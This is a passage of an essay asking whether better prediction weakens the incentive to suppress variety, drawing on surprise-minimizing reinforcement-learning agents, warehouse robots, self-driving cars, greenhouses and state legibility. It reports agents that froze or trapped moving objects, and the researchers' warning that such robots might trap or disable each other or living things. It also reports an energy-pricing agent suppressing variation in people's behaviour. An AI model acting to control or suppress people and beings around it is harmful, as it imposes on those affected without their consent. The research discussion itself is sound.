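| IC2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With the certainty reward, the ignorant agent gains three bits a step by building the fence and the agent with perfect predictions gains nothing, which is consistent with the reply from abundant computation. With niche creation, both agents gain three bits. With IC2, the ignorant agent gains nothing and the agent with perfect predictions gains three bits. The IC2 penalty is on average roughly H(q̄) minus the average entropy of the individual beliefs, so an agent that tracks the goat more closely loses more when the goat moves. Better prediction can therefore remove, preserve or create an incentive to fence in the goat, depending on the reward.

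Rhinehart and colleagues draw a similar distinction. An agent that minimizes only the uncertainty of its beliefs will not resist predictable changes, while one that minimizes the variety of states it believes it has visited will try to stop the world from changing. They chose the second goal because they expected it to produce more complex behaviour.

They ran the agents in three simulated environments. The first had an empty room and a busy one, where two or five particles moved until the agent permanently froze them by "tagging" them. In the larger version, a 15 by 15 grid, the agent could see a 5 by 5 area. In the second environment, the agent faced approaching monsters and could only turn and shoot. In the third, a box bounced around a large room, and the agent could freeze it or trap it against a wall. The team trained each method three times and evaluated it on 150 attempts in all.

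The IC2 agent found the moving objects and stopped them. An agent trained with the earlier surprise-minimizing method tended to hide from them, often in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the objects and watched them without interfering. In the third environment, an agent rewarded for both niche creation and gaining information often trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest it did this because a moving box still provided some information.

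These agents show that rewarding sameness can produce suppression, and that an agent can need a good model before it suppresses anything. As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, an agent has no incentive to control objects that it doesn't know exist. But the experiments can't show whether an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, leads to the same behaviour. Tagging a particle also took only one step, so the agents would have saved little effort by only watching. Rhinehart and colleagues warn against careless use of their method. They expect several such robots in one place to learn to trap or disable each other, and they think a robot might trap or destroy living things around it unless it judged that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

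### The experiment that is missing

Later studies have used surprise minimization for more practical purposes. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward of an agent that set energy prices in a simulation. Energy use became steadier than with the ordinary reward. The agent used prices to suppress variation in simulated people's behaviour, but its designers had asked for steadiness.

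*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that chooses between minimizing and maximizing surprise, depending on which gives it more control over the entropy of what it experiences. In a static maze, an agent that only minimizes surprise has little to do. In this design, a preference for order is a setting that can suit one environment and not another. The paper again compares goals rather than levels of predictive ability.

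None of these studies varies an agent's predictive capacity while keeping its goal and the resources it needs to act fixed. An experiment that did so would test the reply from abundant computation most directly, but it may not exist yet. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) is useful for describing such an experiment because its framework sets separate limits on what an agent can observe, do and compute. An experimenter could vary the limit on computation and hold the other two constant.

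Suppose an agent has to carry parcels across a room full of moving objects. It earns a reward only for deliveries, loses 10 points for each collision and loses 2 points for each object it permanently freezes. If an object would otherwise cause 0.5 collisions on average, the agent should freeze it, because the expected loss from collisions is 5 points. If better forecasts cut the average to 0.1 collisions, the expected loss falls to 1 point and the agent should let the object move. Freezing is worthwhile only above 0.2 expected collisions. The experimenter would train agents with forecasting models of increasing quality and count how many objects each agent froze.

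Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- All the agents should have the same sensors and the same planner. A better planner might also find better ways to freeze objects, and the experiment could not then separate the two effects.
- The measure of variety should be the true positions of the objects, which Rhinehart and colleagues also recorded. An agent that hides in a corner sees a steady picture while the room stays as varied as ever.
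- Some objects should move in regular patterns and others at random. If the reply is right, better models should save the regular objects but not the random ones.
- The agent should have the option of buying a bumper, so that buffering can compete with freezing.
- The price of freezing should take several values, because a single price might lie so far from the switching point that no forecast would change the agent's choice.

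In another version, the agent could also use a better model to identify the few objects that cause most of the collisions. If modelling and suppression are complements, as in part of the earlier illustration with prices, the agent might then freeze more objects as its model improved, at least at first.

Even a clear result would apply directly only to small worlds. Lewandowski and colleagues observe that a researcher can usually scale up an agent until its capacity exceeds that of its simulated environment, which is impossible for an agent embedded in its world. For example, a simulated courier may learn to model its room perfectly, which a real courier could not do for a city.

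### Robots and the floors they work on

Amazon has faced the parcel carrier's choice in its warehouses. Its older robots, which came from its 2012 purchase of Kiva Systems, carry shelves across floors marked with a grid of coded stickers and fenced to keep people out. These robots need little ability to predict because almost nothing unexpected happens on the floor. In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a robot designed to move carts across floors where people are also walking. Proteus detects people and adjusts its movements, so Amazon no longer has to separate robots from people everywhere.

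Better prediction seems to have replaced suppression here, but other explanations are possible. Cameras, laser sensors and the software behind them all became cheaper, and a robot that only stops when something blocks its way needs very little prediction. Safety rules also influence where companies need fences, however well the robots predict. Amazon still runs fenced floors, and with good reason, since robots can move faster and pack shelves more tightly where nobody is walking. Even perfect prediction wouldn't remove that advantage, because a person in the aisle would still be in the way.

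Self-driving cars have followed a similar course. In 1997 Californian engineers demonstrated cars that drove themselves on a closed stretch of motorway near San Diego, some of them by following magnets buried in the lane. As late as 2018 some people in the industry, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, suggested that pedestrians should learn to behave more predictably around the cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars use ordinary streets, without magnets in the road or special rules for pedestrians, and carry many sensors and software that predicts what other road users will do.

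Here too, better prediction coincided with less demand for simplification, but Waymo doesn't own the streets. Burying magnets or fencing off pavements would have required consent and money from many public authorities, so the company might have had to learn to predict pedestrians even if controlling them would have been easier for its cars. Warehouse owners don't face this obstacle, and fences have lasted longer in warehouses. Waymo also chooses where it operates and maps those areas in detail beforehand. Limiting the service to suitable streets lets it avoid variety without removing it.

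### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls fitting the surroundings to the machine "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope", which means the space a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) argues that people have been "enveloping the world for decades" without fully realizing it. A dishwasher comes with its own envelope, a closed box in which jets of hot water can clean plates without needing to distinguish them. Manufacturers built larger envelopes inside factories. Floridi thought the practice had since spread everywhere, and that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit their limited abilities, not because the vehicles had become intelligent.

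Floridi feared that technologies might shape people's physical and conceptual surroundings and leave people to adjust, because that was the best or only way to make things work. On this view, weak machines cause homogenization, so stronger ones should reduce it. But Floridi also called enveloping, the reshaping of surroundings to suit machines, robust and cumulative, and he did not expect it to recede.

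Floridi's examples combine two processes that affect variety differently. The dishwasher provides steady conditions in a small space and leaves the kitchen as it was. Floridi (2013) later described enveloping mainly as the spread of more and more sensors, satellites, communicating devices and radio tags. A radio tag on every box in a warehouse lets a machine tell apart boxes that previously looked the same, without making the boxes more alike. In terms of the law of requisite variety, tags raise the information in the regulator's response, while requiring all boxes to be the same size lowers the entropy of the disturbance. Much of what Floridi calls enveloping is therefore an investment in prediction.

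Tracking tags work only if everyone uses compatible readers and codes, so a company that wants to track a thousand kinds of box may first have to impose one kind of label. An envelope, meaning an environment built around a machine's limits, can also remain useful after those limits are overcome. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Floridi's later book notes that a dishwasher produces the same result as washing by hand through a drastically different process. A robot that could wash dishes by hand would not necessarily replace the dishwasher, because a closed box can use hotter water and needs no cameras.

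Floridi wrote before the recent advances in machine learning, when he could say that AI was not even competing with human intelligence. Since then, robots and cars have spread into less controlled places, which counts at least partly against his explanation of driverless vehicles. Total enveloping may not have fallen, though, because better machines also lead people to use more of them, and each may bring its own envelope.

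### Greenhouses and forecasts

A farmer can deal with the weather by predicting it or by shutting it out. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who treat better prediction as a substitute for risk management, have compared weather forecasts with greenhouses in this way. A forecast helps a farmer decide what to plant and when. A greenhouse makes the weather matter less, so growers who have already built one have less use for forecasts, and few will buy better ones.

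Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) argue in *Forecasting Profitability* that a perfect forecast is better for farmers than insurance. Insurance lets farmers ignore risk and choose whatever gives the highest expected profit, but a perfect forecast lets them fit their choices to the weather that arrives.

A hypothetical farm shows how insurance, forecasts and a controlled environment compare. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A hardy crop earns 6 in any year, and a thirsty crop earns 12 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one. A farmer with fair insurance plants the thirsty crop and receives 7 every year. A farmer with perfect forecasts plants the thirsty crop before wet years and the hardy one before dry years, and earns 9 on average. An irrigated greenhouse produces 12 every year but costs 4 a year to run and pay off, which leaves its owner 8. That is more than the insured farmer receives but less than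 the farmer with perfect forecasts earns, so in this example perfect forecasts remove the financial reason to build the greenhouse.

The farmer with forecasts has more varied fields, because she changes crops from year to year, and a more varied income, which swings between 6 and 12. In Rosenzweig and Udry's estimates for India, farmers who used skilled forecasts also had higher but more variable profits on average. The forecasts helped them profit from variable weather instead of protecting them from it. A farmer who cares mainly about steady income could therefore prefer insurance or a greenhouse even if forecasts were perfect.

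If the greenhouse's yearly cost falls from 4 to 2, its owner keeps 10 and does better than a farmer with perfect forecasts, because a forecast can't prevent a dry year. Falling construction costs could therefore lead farmers to build more greenhouses even as forecasts improved, and someone who looked only at the number of greenhouses might wrongly conclude that forecasts had no effect. Growers may also want greenhouses for reasons unrelated to uncertain weather, such as a longer growing season, lower water use and protection from some pests.

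Greenhouse growers still need weather forecasts. *Quantifying the role of weather forecast error* (Payne, Hemming and colleagues, 2022) studies how forecast errors affect predictions of a greenhouse's energy use and its trading on the power market. The outdoor temperature no longer affects the plants directly, but it still affects the heating bill, so prediction and enclosure are complements for these growers. Most farmland will never be under glass, and the people who work it remain directly exposed to the weather. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) argues that climate change is making the weather more uncertain and timely forecasts more important. If forecasts keep improving while the weather grows more uncertain, outdoor farmers could still face more uncertainty than their parents did.

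### States that simplified in order to see

Governments have simplified people and landscapes on a much larger scale than any farmer. The political scientist James Scott explained why in his 1998 book, *Seeing Like a State*. According to *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024), Scott used the book to interpret his long research on resistance to government through one concept, legibility. A society is legible when officials can see and record it well enough to tax it, conscript its people and plan for it.

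Officials in the capital had difficulty keeping track of a premodern village. Its people might share a few first names, and each district might have its own measures and customs of land use. Officials lacked the means to record all this, so they often changed the village to fit the records. They imposed surnames so that they could tax individuals. In one of Scott's best-known examples, German officials replaced mixed woods with even rows of a single species, which let foresters estimate the timber from a simple table. The first planting did well, but later ones grew poorly, partly because the simplified forest had lost much of what kept its soil fertile.

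These reforms are the closest historical match to the incentive Sotala proposed for AI systems, and the failing forests match his warning about unfamiliar behaviour. The reforms also led to a loss of knowledge, because residents could often predict these places well. Henry Farrell, in *High Modernism made our world*, notes that Scott preferred the knowledge people build up about their land, the weather and how to live with one another. A reform that makes a district easier for officials to predict can make the residents' knowledge useless.

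*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares classification by machine learning on abundant data with the older style of administration that Scott called "high modernism", which reduced rich social relationships to a few standard categories. Machine learning also sorts people into categories, but it discards much less information and can use far narrower ones. Netflix, for example, assigns each viewer to one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and adjusts its categories as viewers' choices change, so it can sort viewers without first making their tastes more alike.

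In the nineteenth century, Baron Haussmann cut wide boulevards through the cramped alleys of Paris, making the city easier to watch and control. Farrell and Fourcade write that there is "no need for a new Haussmann", because phones, cars, purchases and doorbell cameras now reveal where people go. A government that can track people through alleys has one less reason to replace the alleys with boulevards. This is probably the best example outside the laboratory of better information weakening a motive for homogenization.

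Farrell and Fourcade's argument is about motives, and they don't measure whether cities or societies have become more varied. Haussmann's boulevards also improved traffic and sanitation, and a planner with perfect surveillance might still want those benefits. Many organizations that use the new methods are companies, which usually lack the power to rebuild a city, whatever their motives.

Credit in the United States shows how law can produce the same pattern. Until the 1970s, lenders judged applicants by broad categories such as sex, race and marital status, and refused loans across whole neighbourhoods. They now score individuals, and some use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. According to Farrell and Fourcade, individual scoring flourished only after the law explicitly forbade discrimination by category. Computers made individual scoring practical and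 the law banned the cheaper method, so we can't tell from the history of lending alone how much each contributed.

Finer sorting can also create uniformity. Farrell and Fourcade describe platforms that show people more of what they, and others like them, have wanted to see before, which helps create self-reinforcing groups. Society may then have more kinds of group while the people within each become more alike. People used to notice when officials put them in a category, and could resist it, exploit it or grow into it. They are less able to respond to a category they never see, so the organization avoids the reactions that can make a public forecast wrong.

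The new methods also depend on much of the old standardization. A lender can't score an applicant without a name, an address and an account number that refer to the same person in every database. Governments and companies imposed those conventions when they had far less data, and they have little reason to abolish them now. Standards also let strangers deal with each other. Farrell and Fourcade mention that buyers sorted grain, lumber and meat into standard grades to trade them at scale. Traders on opposite sides of an ocean still need a description both accept, even if a buyer with excellent sensors could assess every sack of wheat separately.
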